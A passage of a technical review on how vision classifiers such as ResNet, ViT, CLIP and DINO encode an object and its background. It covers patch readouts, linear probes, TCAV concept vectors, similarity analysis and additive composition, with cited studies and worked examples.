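The readout also depends on the form of the head. Karjauv trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet, one with the usual linear head and one with a three-layer head. Their accuracy was similar, at 70.5 and 71.4 per cent, but the true class ranked first at 52.8 per cent of object locations with the linear head and only 16.3 per cent with the three-layer head. This is possibly because the deeper head relies on combinations of features, such as a beak and a wing, that occur together only after pooling. A poor patch-by-patch readout is therefore weak evidence that the grid fails to separate object from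 background.

The original DINO transformer, which learns without labels, is another example. Karjauv trained a linear head for COCO on its frozen image-level features, then applied the head patch by patch. It ranked the correct class first for only 16.1 per cent of the object patches. Yet in the figure-ground study, a probe on a DINO model of the same size correctly sorted 97.5 per cent of patches as object or background. The datasets and layers differ, but those differences alone can't explain so large a gap. A patch's features can show that it belongs to an object without showing the object's class, at least in a form that a head trained on whole images can use.

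### Object information in the background

Applying the head to patch tokens predates the dense readout. In 2023, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig did this with several label-trained transformers, using ImageNet images with outlined objects (*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*). In the final layer of ViT-B/32, which divides each image into 49 patches, the true class had the highest logit at 71.9 per cent of object tokens and 56.2 per cent of background tokens.

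Vilas and her co-authors then tested where the patches get this class information. When they blocked all attention between different patch tokens, the overall share fell from 60.7 to 0.1 per cent. Blocking attention between the patch tokens and the class token did not change it. The patches therefore get the class information from one another, not from the class token. The drop to almost zero exaggerates how much they depend on one another, since a network trained with attention between patches may break down without it.

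They also deleted tokens from the input. Without the object, the share among background tokens fell from 56.2 to 38.7 per cent, and without the background, the share among object tokens fell from 71.9 to 44.7 per cent. Both results fit poorly with Karjauv's. In the dense readout, hiding the background did not change the results at object locations. With the object hidden, the true class ranked first at even one background location in only 24.4 per cent of the images for ViT-B/16. That figure should be higher than a share of all tokens, because an image counts if just one location qualifies.

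The shape of the removed region may explain much of this. Hiding a bounding box covers the whole albatross, and hiding everything outside the box leaves some sea visible around the bird. Deleting everything outside the bird's outline leaves no sea, but deleting the bird may leave the tip of a wing in a 32-pixel patch that counts as background. Both differences would shift the results in the observed direction. The networks and removal methods also differ, so it remains unclear how much a transformer's object tokens depend on context.

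In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) computed the cosine similarity between the image vector and each final patch vector, then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's box. It did in 42.7 per cent of images for a label-trained ViT and 68.4 per cent for a ResNet. Registers are extra tokens that other researchers introduced to stop some background patches from taking on abnormally large values. Adding them to the ViT lowered its score slightly, to 41.5 per cent.

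These scores need to be compared with chance. If boxes covered 40 per cent of the average image, patches picked at random would score 40 per cent. The comparison with the ResNet is also uneven, because its image vector is the average of its grid, so locations with large values resemble it by construction. Its grid squares are also coarser, and Shi and colleagues found that enlarging the ViT's patches from 16 to 28 pixels alone raised the score from 44 to 52 per cent.

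In a more informative experiment, Shi and colleagues hid the patches most similar to the image vector, which lie mainly in the background, and classified the image again. Accuracy did not fall even when they hid more than half of all patches, and in some settings it rose by about 1 point. Hiding the least similar patches lowered accuracy by up to 60 points. The final vectors at background locations thus closely resemble the image vector, although the pixels there contribute little to the decision. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network moves information about the object into the background during training, which they call lazy aggregation. This differs from using the sea to recognise an albatross, because the vectors at the sea's locations hold information about the bird.

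Results from restricting attention support this account. In a small ViT, the most similar patch was inside the object's bounding box in 50.1 per cent of images. Limiting attention in every layer to small windows raised this to 59.8 per cent but lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Spreading object information across the grid seems to be part of how these transformers reach their accuracy.

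### Recovering one object from another's tokens

In a scene with two objects, each is part of the other's background. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, used this to measure how much the features at different places mix. They assembled 16,288 COCO images in six groups. In one group, every image contains a cat or a dog as the main object and a chair, bench, bed or couch as the secondary one. They balanced the combinations so a probe could not predict the secondary object from the main one.

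The experiment then used linear probes to identify each object from various parts of the grid. The table compares the last layers of a ViT trained on ImageNet labels and a convolutional ResNet. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 for the main object and 0.25 for the secondary one.

| Features given to the probe | Main object, ViT | Main object, ResNet | Secondary object, ViT | Secondary object, ResNet |
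|---|---|---|---|---|
| One location chosen at random | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average over the other object | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

A probe can therefore tell a cat from a dog fairly reliably using only the features over the couch. In the ViT, the features over the animal do only slightly better, at 0.93. Information about the secondary object spreads less. A probe for that object scores 0.80 on the features over it, but only 0.60 on those over the main object. This asymmetry makes sense for a network trained to produce one label per image, because the cat is more relevant to that label than the couch.

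Khajuria and colleagues attribute the ResNet's lower figures to its architecture, because convolution cannot carry information freely across the grid. But the ResNet comes from CLIP and learned from captions instead of class labels, so the difference could also come from training. The gap also nearly disappears for the secondary object (0.59 against 0.60). Some of the apparent mixing has simpler causes. A randomly chosen location sometimes falls on the object in question, and the researchers preferred pairs of objects that interact, so a patch over the edge of the couch may well contain part of the dog.

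The results across layers resemble those of the figure-ground probes. In the ViT and several other models, the features over the secondary object identify it best before the final layers. Khajuria and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which favours the objects that matter for the task. A probe on the class token of the label-trained ViT identified both objects correctly in 49 per cent of cases, the lowest rate among the models but well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among the eight combinations.

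### From the grid to the image vector

A grid that separates object from background badly can still produce a good image vector. In the earlier example of average pooling, "albatross" led "seashore" by 9 at the 10 bird locations but trailed by 3 at the other 39, and lost. Suppose attention carries enough information about the bird into the sea vectors to turn that deficit into a lead of 1. The average lead is then (10 × 9 + 39 × 1)/49 = 2.6, and the classifier gives the right answer. But "albatross" now leads at every location, so the head's local predictions no longer show where the bird is. Swin and MaxViT are closer to this case, while ResNet-50 is closer to the original one.

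In a class-token model, the grid and the image vector are less closely linked. The figure-ground information peaks in the middle layers, early enough for later blocks to use it, but the probe study did not test whether they do. They may not, since Vilas and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the class from individual tokens of ViT-B/32 and found that the probes' scores did not predict which tokens mattered for the model's decision.

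Good spatial separation does not show what the image vector contains. Suppose a model uses average pooling, and an ideal figure-ground probe, wᵀh + b, equals +1 at every object location and −1 at every background location. Applied to the image vector, the probe gives the average of these values, 2a − 1, where a is the share of the grid that the object covers. For a bird on 10 of 49 locations, this is −0.59. The pooled value depends only on the bird's size in the grid. It is the same for an albatross over the sea and an equally large albatross over a meadow, so it does not show whether the image vector also encodes the sea.

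## Testing the image vector for labelled concepts

Researchers train a linear probe on the image vector to find out whether it encodes the sea as well as the albatross. They can also treat the probe's weights as a direction in feature space, called the concept vector, and test how the class scores change along it. Both methods depend on labelled photographs, so anything those photographs share besides the labelled concept can affect the result.

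### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to track how classes become linearly separable from layer to layer, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet-152, a probe for 300 classes reaches its highest accuracy only at the end of the network, while the accuracy of a probe that separates animals from objects levels off around layer 124.

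Testing for another property, such as "sea in the picture", takes the same steps. The researcher runs photographs with and without sea through the frozen classifier and stores each image vector h. The researcher then trains a probe, a logistic regression with weight vector v and constant c, to bring σ(v·h + c) close to 1 for photographs with sea and close to 0 for the others. The researcher applies the probe to new photographs and counts the correct answers.

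Probes must be tested on new photographs because, with 100 training images and 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to ResNet-50 features, using 100 photographs for each. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81 per cent.

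Two controls help to interpret such a score. The first is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. Accuracy on new images should then fall to chance. If it does not, the test is faulty, for example because some of the test photographs, with their shuffled labels, were also used to fit the probe. The second is to repeat the probe on an untrained network with random weights, which can do surprisingly well. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) predicted the positions of objects in artificial scenes from the class token of DINOv3, a transformer trained without class labels. The predictions explained 88 per cent of the variance in position (R² = 0.88). The same architecture with random weights reached an R² of up to 0.66, although it did much worse on the positions of small animals.

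Neither control detects a probe that infers one property from another. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana, is decodable from grey photographs. The colour is not in the picture, so the probe must rely on something related to it, largely the object's identity. Likewise, a probe for the sea could succeed by detecting albatrosses. Ruling this out requires test images that show each bird equally often over sea and over land.

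### What the image vector keeps besides the class

Training a network to classify one property weakens its encoding of other properties but does not erase it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed this with artificial images, each containing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to classify one of the three properties, using seven of its ten values, and then fitted probes for all three.

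A probe could decode colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50, and shape and texture above chance. Training the network to classify one of these properties raised the probe's accuracy for that property, unless it was already perfect. Accuracy for the other two fell, but generally stayed above the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing. The same pattern held for ResNet-50's image vector, taken after average pooling.

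Training can make a property harder to decode even when it predicts the label. When shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network than shape. When shape and texture each predicted it perfectly, shape was easier to decode than texture. In some AlexNet layers, the property that was harder to decode had become harder to decode than it was before training. The property that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network.

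The experiment most relevant to backgrounds varied how often a second property matched the label. At most levels of correlation, training made the second property harder to decode or left it about the same, but when it matched the label in 90 per cent of cases, it became slightly easier to decode. By analogy, a network should retain more information about the sea if it appears with nearly every albatross than if it appears with half of them. The analogy is loose, because the properties tested (shape, colour and texture) all belong to the object, and a real background fills most of the picture.

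*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines position in ResNets trained to classify rendered objects from 117 categories against random backgrounds. When object positions varied more in the training images, position was easier to decode from the middle layers but harder to decode from the image vector. The last layers apparently reduce information about position when it varies in the training images without affecting the class.

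Average pooling discards the layout of the grid, but the pooled vector can still carry some information about position. Convolutional networks usually pad the image border with zeros, so a channel can respond differently near an edge. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" in ResNet-50 often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. They suspect that padding makes this possible. Probes on pooled features still showed the pattern, though much less.

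DINOv3 encodes an object's position in both its class token and its average patch token. Replacing the class token with the average patch token lowered R² from 0.88 to 0.82 overall, but raised it from 0.87 to 0.91 for small animals. These scenes differ from the ones Xie and colleagues used, so the results do not establish that training without labels preserves more information about position. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that the position of the patches themselves is reduced to about two dimensions towards the end of DINO, which is still enough to encode a row and a column. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined two visual backbones and found that patch position is largely lost by their last layers.

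The final layer can also retain simple visual properties. *IRIS* (2026) predicted the orientation of striped patterns from the average patch token of vision transformers. R² exceeded 0.95 in every layer and model tested, even in layers where orientation no longer organised the geometry. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), probes for texture classes did best on the deepest of three layers in every model except the generative transformer iGPT.

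ImageNet has scene classes such as "seashore" and "valley", so the classification head already works as a linear probe for the scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) showed classifiers only the background, and some of their predictions were scene classes, so the image vector can encode the scene when no object is present. All the models also predicted the missing object's class more often than the 0.1 per cent expected by chance, with the highest rates for the transformer BEiT and the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

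Decoding the background while an object is present is a stricter test. Khajuria and colleagues came close to this with a class-token probe that recovered a secondary object along with the main one far more often than chance. But a secondary object such as a couch is only one item in a background and does not determine the scene. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the final logits of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, can often reveal the number or colour of background objects, although the two highest logits alone contain little of this information. These models have to answer questions about any part of a picture, so a classifier trained on one label per image may well keep less information about the background.

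### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

In 2018, Kim and colleagues extended the probe into a test of which concepts influence a class, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The concept vector v is the weight vector of a probe for the concept, scaled to length one. For an image x with features h(x) at the chosen layer, the sensitivity of class k is the rate at which its logit z_k changes as the features move along v:

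S_k(x) = ∇z_k(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the images of class k, the set X_k, for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV_k = |{x ∈ X_k : S_k(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

A score of 0.9 for "sea" and "albatross" means that a small step towards "sea" raises the albatross logit in nine out of ten albatross photographs. The score doesn't measure the size of the increase.

At the image vector, the logit for class k is w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is the head's weight vector for that class, so its gradient is w_k for every image. The sensitivity is therefore w_k·v for every image, and the score can only be 0 or 1. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class also changes all these sensitivities without changing any prediction.

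Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) used this freedom in *How to Probe* to build two linear classifiers that make identical predictions from the same frozen features. They then applied a method that attributes each prediction to parts of the input, using pictures made up of several photographs. The method placed 65.7 per cent of the positive evidence on the correct photograph for one classifier and 11.9 per cent for the other.

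Using the probability p_k instead of the logit avoids the problem. The sensitivity becomes p_k(w_k·v − Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ·v), which is positive if a step along v raises class k's logit by more than the probability-weighted average for all classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used probabilities, and counted how often the sensitivity was positive over images of the concept instead of images of the class. In ResNet-50, a step towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent for most other classes. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that concept vectors from different layers can be inconsistent and lead to conflicting conclusions.

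The probe's weight vector may also differ from the direction in which the concept moves the features. In the earlier oblique example, adding water moves the image vector along (0.8, 0.6), but the probe that recovers the amount of water points along (0, 1). With head weights (1, −4/3), adding water doesn't change the albatross score. The sensitivity along (0, 1) is −4/3, however, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that water lowers the score.

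Subtracting the mean features of images without water from the mean features of images with water gives the right direction if albatrosses are equally common in both groups. The two methods mostly gave similar vectors in the ResNet-50 experiments, so the discrepancy may often be small.

### Background in the concept vectors

A concept vector for "boat" may partly be a vector for water. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested for this by training probes only on photographs that lacked the concept. For "horse", for example, they first trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 photographs without a horse that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these from other photographs without horses. Across the 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the real concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary kind.

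The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this overlap comes from the design, since the second probe was trained on images selected with the first. Some may also come from features that different objects share, such as the four legs of a cow mistaken for a horse, rather than from backgrounds. But generated images that strongly activated the vector for "car" did contain vegetation and pieces of road.

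A more direct test replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones. The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained on the objects' outlines to respond where the object is. The features come from the first block of ResNet-50's last stage, two blocks before the final grid. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Probe | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object |
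|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, whole grid | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, pooled features | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline-trained, whole grid | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline-trained, pooled features | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary probes lost about 28 points, while the outline-trained ones lost 4 and 12. Traces of cutting and pasting would affect all four probes, so they cannot easily explain this difference. However, no probe exceeded 61 per cent on the edited images. Those images may be hard for other reasons, such as small objects, since an object needed to cover only 1 per cent of the picture. So the drop probably overstates how much the ordinary probes depended on background.

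*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study of vectors fitted to single grid locations. It used 50 ImageNet classes and 20 concepts from the Pascal VOC dataset, with features from an early, a middle and a late layer of seven networks. Five were classifiers (VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T) and two were object detectors (YOLOv5s and DETR).

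The researchers randomised backgrounds by pasting the objects onto photographs of scenes, patchworks of several scenes, or generated images. They measured performance by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area that either covers. Vectors fitted to all training images together reached an average IoU of 0.23 in early layers and 0.45 in late ones.

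With late-layer vectors trained on ordinary photographs, the IoU for "boat" was 14 per cent higher on water than on arbitrary scenes, but it was also 18 per cent higher on fields and 21 per cent higher on open land, where boats are rare. It fell by 38 per cent in front of machinery, where most other concepts also did worse. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how cluttered the background is, rather than from an association between boats and water. Some results do fit a concept's usual surroundings, such as an 8 per cent gain for "cat" indoors.

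Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that the vectors detect animals less well on roads, which could matter for automated driving, but their figures show little of this effect. For the same kind of vector, the change on roads was −0.9 per cent for "red fox", −0.1 per cent for "horse" and +1.2 per cent for "sheep". Losses were much larger for "boat" and "street sign", at about 10 per cent.

Vectors trained on randomised backgrounds did better on new random backgrounds and no worse, or only slightly worse, on the original photographs. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per training image worked no better than using one. The improvement indicates that some of the bias comes from the example photographs rather than the network. Randomisation also changed the vectors considerably, but vectors from any two randomisation methods differed from each other too, so the size of the change does not measure background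 bias.

A small background response can matter after average pooling. Suppose a "bird" vector gives a response of 2 at the 10 locations over an albatross and 0.5 at the 39 over the sea. A threshold of 1 separates the bird from the sea perfectly. But the vector's response to the image vector is (10 × 2 + 39 × 0.5)/49 = 0.81, and nearly half of that comes from the sea. A concept vector that works well patch by patch can therefore still mix bird and sea when applied to the image vector.

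### Forcing concept vectors apart

Concepts that occur together in the example images tend to get similar vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate them without changing the network. They fitted all concept vectors jointly and minimised

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, L_CAV measures how well they fit the labelled examples, and I is the identity matrix. For vectors of length one, the off-diagonal entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between concept vectors, so the second term penalises every nonzero cosine, with weight α.

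They tested this on the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and ResNet-18, using 40 attributes of celebrity faces and the body parts of artificial birds. After 300 passes over the data, the vectors were almost or completely at right angles in all experiments. They tracked accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than one without it. In most experiments, average AUROC first rose and then settled slightly below its starting value. The change varied by concept, and "pale skin" gained the most while "young" lost the most. A very large α lowered AUROC sharply.

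The experiment closest to testing a background feature added a printed date to 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the rest. A white box often appeared with the date. VGG16 learned to use the date as a shortcut, and its accuracy fell when every test photograph had one. Removing the ordinary concept vector for the date from the features improved accuracy on the dated photographs only slightly and reduced it on clean ones. Removing the orthogonal vector gave good accuracy on both, so that vector isolated the date better.

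However, concept vectors can be orthogonal even when the network does not encode the concepts at right angles. Adding a third coordinate that is always zero to the image vector from the oblique example gives (a + 0.8b, 0.6b, 0). The weights (1, −4/3, 4/3) recover the amount of albatross, a, and the weights (0, 1, 1) give 0.6b, which is proportional to the amount of water. These two weight vectors are perpendicular, yet the cosine between the directions in which albatross and water move the features is still 0.8. With hundreds of dimensions and only 40 concepts, many such solutions can exist. The experiments therefore show that overlapping concepts can have separate readouts, which is closer to decodability than to geometric separation.

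### Unused and overlooked information

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the classifier may not use it. Hermann and Lampinen tested this in a small network with two input features, one easy to extract and one hard. A probe on the last hidden layer could decode the easy feature fairly well even when that feature was unrelated to the label and the network relied on the hard one. In an image classifier, a probe for the sea could use a direction in the null space of the head. Testing whether the sea affects the scores requires changing the features or the head, as in the experiments on Waterbirds.

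A linear probe can fail even when the image vector contains the information. Suppose four image vectors are equally common: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for photographs with sea, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for photographs with meadow. The best-fitting logistic regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero and predicts a 50 per cent chance of sea for every photograph. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for sea and −1 for meadow, so a non-linear probe could classify every photograph correctly.

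Non-linear probes sometimes recover more information than linear ones. Gairola and colleagues, for example, obtained better classification from pretrained features with probes of two or three layers. But Hermann and Lampinen found that non-linear probes barely improved accuracy on the hard feature in networks that were not using it. In those networks, training had probably removed most of the information about the feature or never extracted it.

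The sea in this example could affect the class scores even though the linear probe fails to detect it. If the head's weights for "albatross" are (1, 1), the logit is 2 or −2 over the sea and 0 over a meadow. The average logit is 0 for both backgrounds, but changing the background of any single photograph changes its logit.

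## Comparing images that share an object or a scene

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole image vectors to find which images lie close together in feature space, whereas a probe tests the vectors for one property at a time. RSA doesn't require training a probe, only a set of images and hypotheses about which should be similar.

### Four images and six distances

A researcher compares four photographs: an albatross on plain grey, a cow on the same grey, an empty sea and an empty meadow. The researcher computes an image vector for each photograph and subtracts the mean of the four vectors from each one. The distance between two images is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their vectors across all channels. This distance is 0 for identical patterns, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones.

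The table shows which distances would be small under four hypotheses about what the vector encodes. The last column contains invented measurements.

| Pair | Only the object | Only the scene | Only the kind of image (animal or scene) | Usual pairing | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross, cow | large | small | small | large | 1.4 |
| Sea, meadow | small | large | small | large | 1.4 |
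| Albatross, sea | large | large | large | small | 1.0 |
| Cow, meadow | large | large | large | small | 1.0 |
| Albatross, meadow | large | large | large | large | 1.6 |
| Cow, sea | large | large | large | large | 1.6 |

The two empty scenes would match if the vector encoded only the object, since neither contains an animal, and the two animals would match if it encoded only the scene, since both have the same grey background. To score a hypothesis, the researcher codes each predicted distance as 0 for "small" or 1 for "large" and correlates these values with the measured distances. The correlation is 0.94 for the hypothesis based on the usual pairing and −0.19 for the one based on the kind of image.

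### Animals and their usual scenes

In *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) applied this design to 48 photographs, four for each of six animals and six scenes. The pairs included seagull and seashore, polar bear and ice, and gorilla and jungle. The animals had neutral backgrounds. Animals with similar shapes, such as the polar bear and the gorilla, were paired with different scenes, so body shape alone could not produce the expected pairing.

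The study covered the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. At each layer, the researchers compared the distances with four patterns: low-level image statistics, the twelve categories, animals against scenes, and the usual pairings. They used partial correlations, which measure what one pattern explains beyond the others, because the pairing and category patterns were correlated at 0.62.

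In all four networks, low-level statistics best explained the distances between images in the early layers, the division into animals and scenes best explained those in the middle and later layers, and the usual pairing best explained those in the final fully connected layers. The distances in these final layers also resembled human judgements of how often the pictured things occur together, with correlations peaking at about 0.43 for AlexNet and 0.57 for GoogLeNet.

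In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, however, the only fully connected layer is the classification head, so the result for that layer describes the logits, not the image vector. Some pairing is expected in the logits, because the network must assign class scores even to an empty ice landscape, and animals that live on ice are plausible candidates. AlexNet and VGG have hidden fully connected layers before the head, and the last of these corresponds to the image vector.

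In a second experiment, the researchers examined that layer in AlexNet and tested where the pairing comes from. They pasted six kinds of object, such as buses, dogs and umbrellas, onto six kinds of scene, such as glaciers and landfills. They trained five networks from scratch on each of four sets of 10,500 composites, which differed in how often an object appeared in its assigned scene. They tested the trained networks on objects with neutral backgrounds and on empty scenes.

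With random pairing, the correlation with the assigned pairs was 0.01. It rose to 0.20 when 58 per cent of the images showed the assigned scene, to 0.27 at 83 per cent and to 0.32 at 100 per cent. These values are Fisher-transformed, which barely changes correlations this small. Bracci and colleagues label the random condition 0 per cent, but one image in six still shows the assigned scene by chance, so 17 per cent would be consistent with the other three labels.

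The pairs were arbitrary, so a natural resemblance between object and scene cannot explain this increase. The small training sets limit what the experiment implies about ImageNet classifiers, and Bracci and colleagues present it as a proof of principle. It is still good evidence that an object's usual surroundings can affect the features a network computes for it. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with artificial images suggested something similar about correlated properties.

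### What 162 models have in common

Researchers can extract the main patterns directly from the similarities between images, without starting from fixed hypotheses. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* for the penultimate layers of 162 models, including label-trained classifiers, CLIP and models trained without labels or captions. They used 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection, which covers 1,854 kinds of object.

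For each model, they converted the distance between two image vectors, hᵢ and hⱼ, into a similarity between 0 and 1, exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated the similarity matrix S by WWᵀ, where W has one row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, indicate how strongly each photograph belongs to it.

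For example, an albatross photograph might load 0.8 on a dimension for birds and 0.3 on one for blue, while a gull photograph loads 0.7 and 0.4. Their predicted similarity would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. This method can compare models whose image vectors differ in length because it breaks down similarities between the same photographs, rather than the activations themselves as a dictionary does.

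The researchers matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and measured their average agreement, corrected for chance. This universality score ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. For comparison, repeated runs of the method on a single model typically agreed at 0.84.

Human raters then examined the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. For 80 per cent of the dimensions with high universality, they judged that the photographs shared an object or meaning, and sometimes also a similar appearance. They found no clear pattern in 4 per cent of these dimensions, compared with 78 per cent of those with low universality.

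The loadings support these judgements. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance. In the least universal tenth, differences between photographs of the same kind of object accounted for about 71 per cent. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet, the type of architecture had no significant effect on universality.

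The dimensions shared across models' penultimate layers therefore mainly encode kinds of object. But removing one of these universal dimensions typically reduced the fit to a model's similarities no more than removing a model-specific one, so much of each model's similarity structure reflects differences among photographs of the same kind of object. These differences can include pose, colour and background.

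Neither the ratings nor the variance measure can separate an object from its usual background. A dimension that groups albatrosses, gulls and dolphins may encode sea animals or the sea. If every albatross photograph shows water, a dimension for water will vary between kinds of object and look like a dimension for objects. The THINGS photographs are also centred on their objects. The ranking of models by universality stayed largely the same with ObjectNet, whose photographs are more cluttered, but Mahner and colleagues leave complex scenes to future work.

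### Adding object and background vectors

Photographs of isolated animals and empty scenes do not show how a network represents the two together. The simplest possibility is that the vector for an albatross over the sea is the sum of the albatross vector and the sea vector.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used 300,000 composites of COCO objects and photographed scenes. They scaled all vectors to length one and computed the cosine between each composite's vector and the sum of the vectors for its object alone and its background alone. Among ViT-B/16 models, the average cosine was 0.82 for CLIP, 0.91 for SigLIP 2 (a newer model of the same type), 0.72 for a model trained on ImageNet-1K labels, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns without labels. A ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-1K labels also averaged 0.66.

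Zaazou and Thomas conclude that models trained on captions combine object and background almost by addition. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because even a network that completely ignored the background of a composite would have a cosine of 1/√2 = 0.71 if the background's vector were at right angles to the object's. That is about the same as the ImageNet transformer's score.

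The score can also be high when the object and background vectors do not add up to the composite's vector, because the measure does not subtract the mean vector and models such as CLIP place all natural images within a narrow cone. If every pair of images had a cosine similarity of 0.88, a composite compared with an unrelated object and background would score (2 × 0.88)/√(2 + 2 × 0.88) = 0.91. Scores for mismatched objects and backgrounds would show how much of the result comes from this cone.

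Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, used a measure that accounts for the mean. They worked with synthetic pictures of two coloured animals. To obtain a vector for an object, such as a red bear, they averaged the image vectors of all pictures that contained it. They obtained vectors for concepts, such as "red" and "bear", in the same way. They then predicted each picture's vector ĥ as a sum of object or concept vectors and computed the share of variance it explained:

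R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is a picture's actual vector, h̄ is the mean of h over all pictures, and both sums run over all pictures. The table gives R² for CLIP's image encoder and for an untrained encoder, with and without separate vectors for the two positions in a picture.

| Vectors added | CLIP, positions ignored | CLIP, positions included | Untrained, positions ignored | Untrained, positions included |
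|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Objects | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Concepts alone explain up to 71 per cent of the variance, and objects add another 13 points (roughly 10 in the paper's summary of its image and text results). The 71 per cent figure depends heavily on including position among the concepts. Without it, the concept vectors for a red bear beside a blue lion have the same sum as those for a blue bear beside a red lion. Untrained networks score well above zero, so training accounts for only part of the additive structure.

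An intervention confirmed that the object vectors carry information about objects. Subtracting them from the image vectors lowered the accuracy of new probes for objects from 96 to 1 per cent, while subtracting the concept vectors lowered it only to 85 per cent. Replacing one object's vector with another's made the intended picture the closest to the edited vector in 94 per cent of cases.

The "scenes" in these experiments are pairs of synthetic objects rather than places, and CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels. The experiments suggest how a classifier might combine two objects, but they do not measure how it combines an object with its background, such as an albatross with the sea.

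### From distances to angles

The effects of an object and a background on the image vector can add without being geometrically separate. Let u be the change in the vector when an albatross appears, and v the change when sea replaces meadow. If the changes add, the vectors for an empty meadow, an albatross over a meadow, an empty sea and an albatross over the sea are the corners of a parallelogram. The changes are geometrically separate only if u and v are perpendicular, which makes the parallelogram a rectangle.

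In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that the right angle matters for generalisation. Suppose a researcher trains linear probes for the bird and the sea on three of the four corners, until each boundary has the widest possible margin. The probes can both classify the fourth corner correctly and give the same probabilities whichever three corners they were trained on only if the four corners form a rectangle.

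In the earlier oblique example, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), a probe can mistake an empty background for the object. If the empty meadow is at (0, 0) and the training set omits the empty sea, the widest-margin boundary for "albatross" lies halfway between the empty meadow and the albatross over the meadow, where the first coordinate is 0.5. The empty sea is at (0.8, 0.6), so the probe labels it "albatross". With v = (0, 1), the same boundary would classify the empty sea correctly.

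The same paper tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models and found an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different properties, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Sums of one vector per property explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, so the structure was only partly additive. An earlier workshop paper, *The Independent Compositional Subspace Hypothesis for the Structure of CLIP's Last Layer* (Wolff, Brendel and Wolff, 2023), also found that directions for colour, size, number, camera view and pattern were nearly perpendicular to one another and to those for the image's subject.

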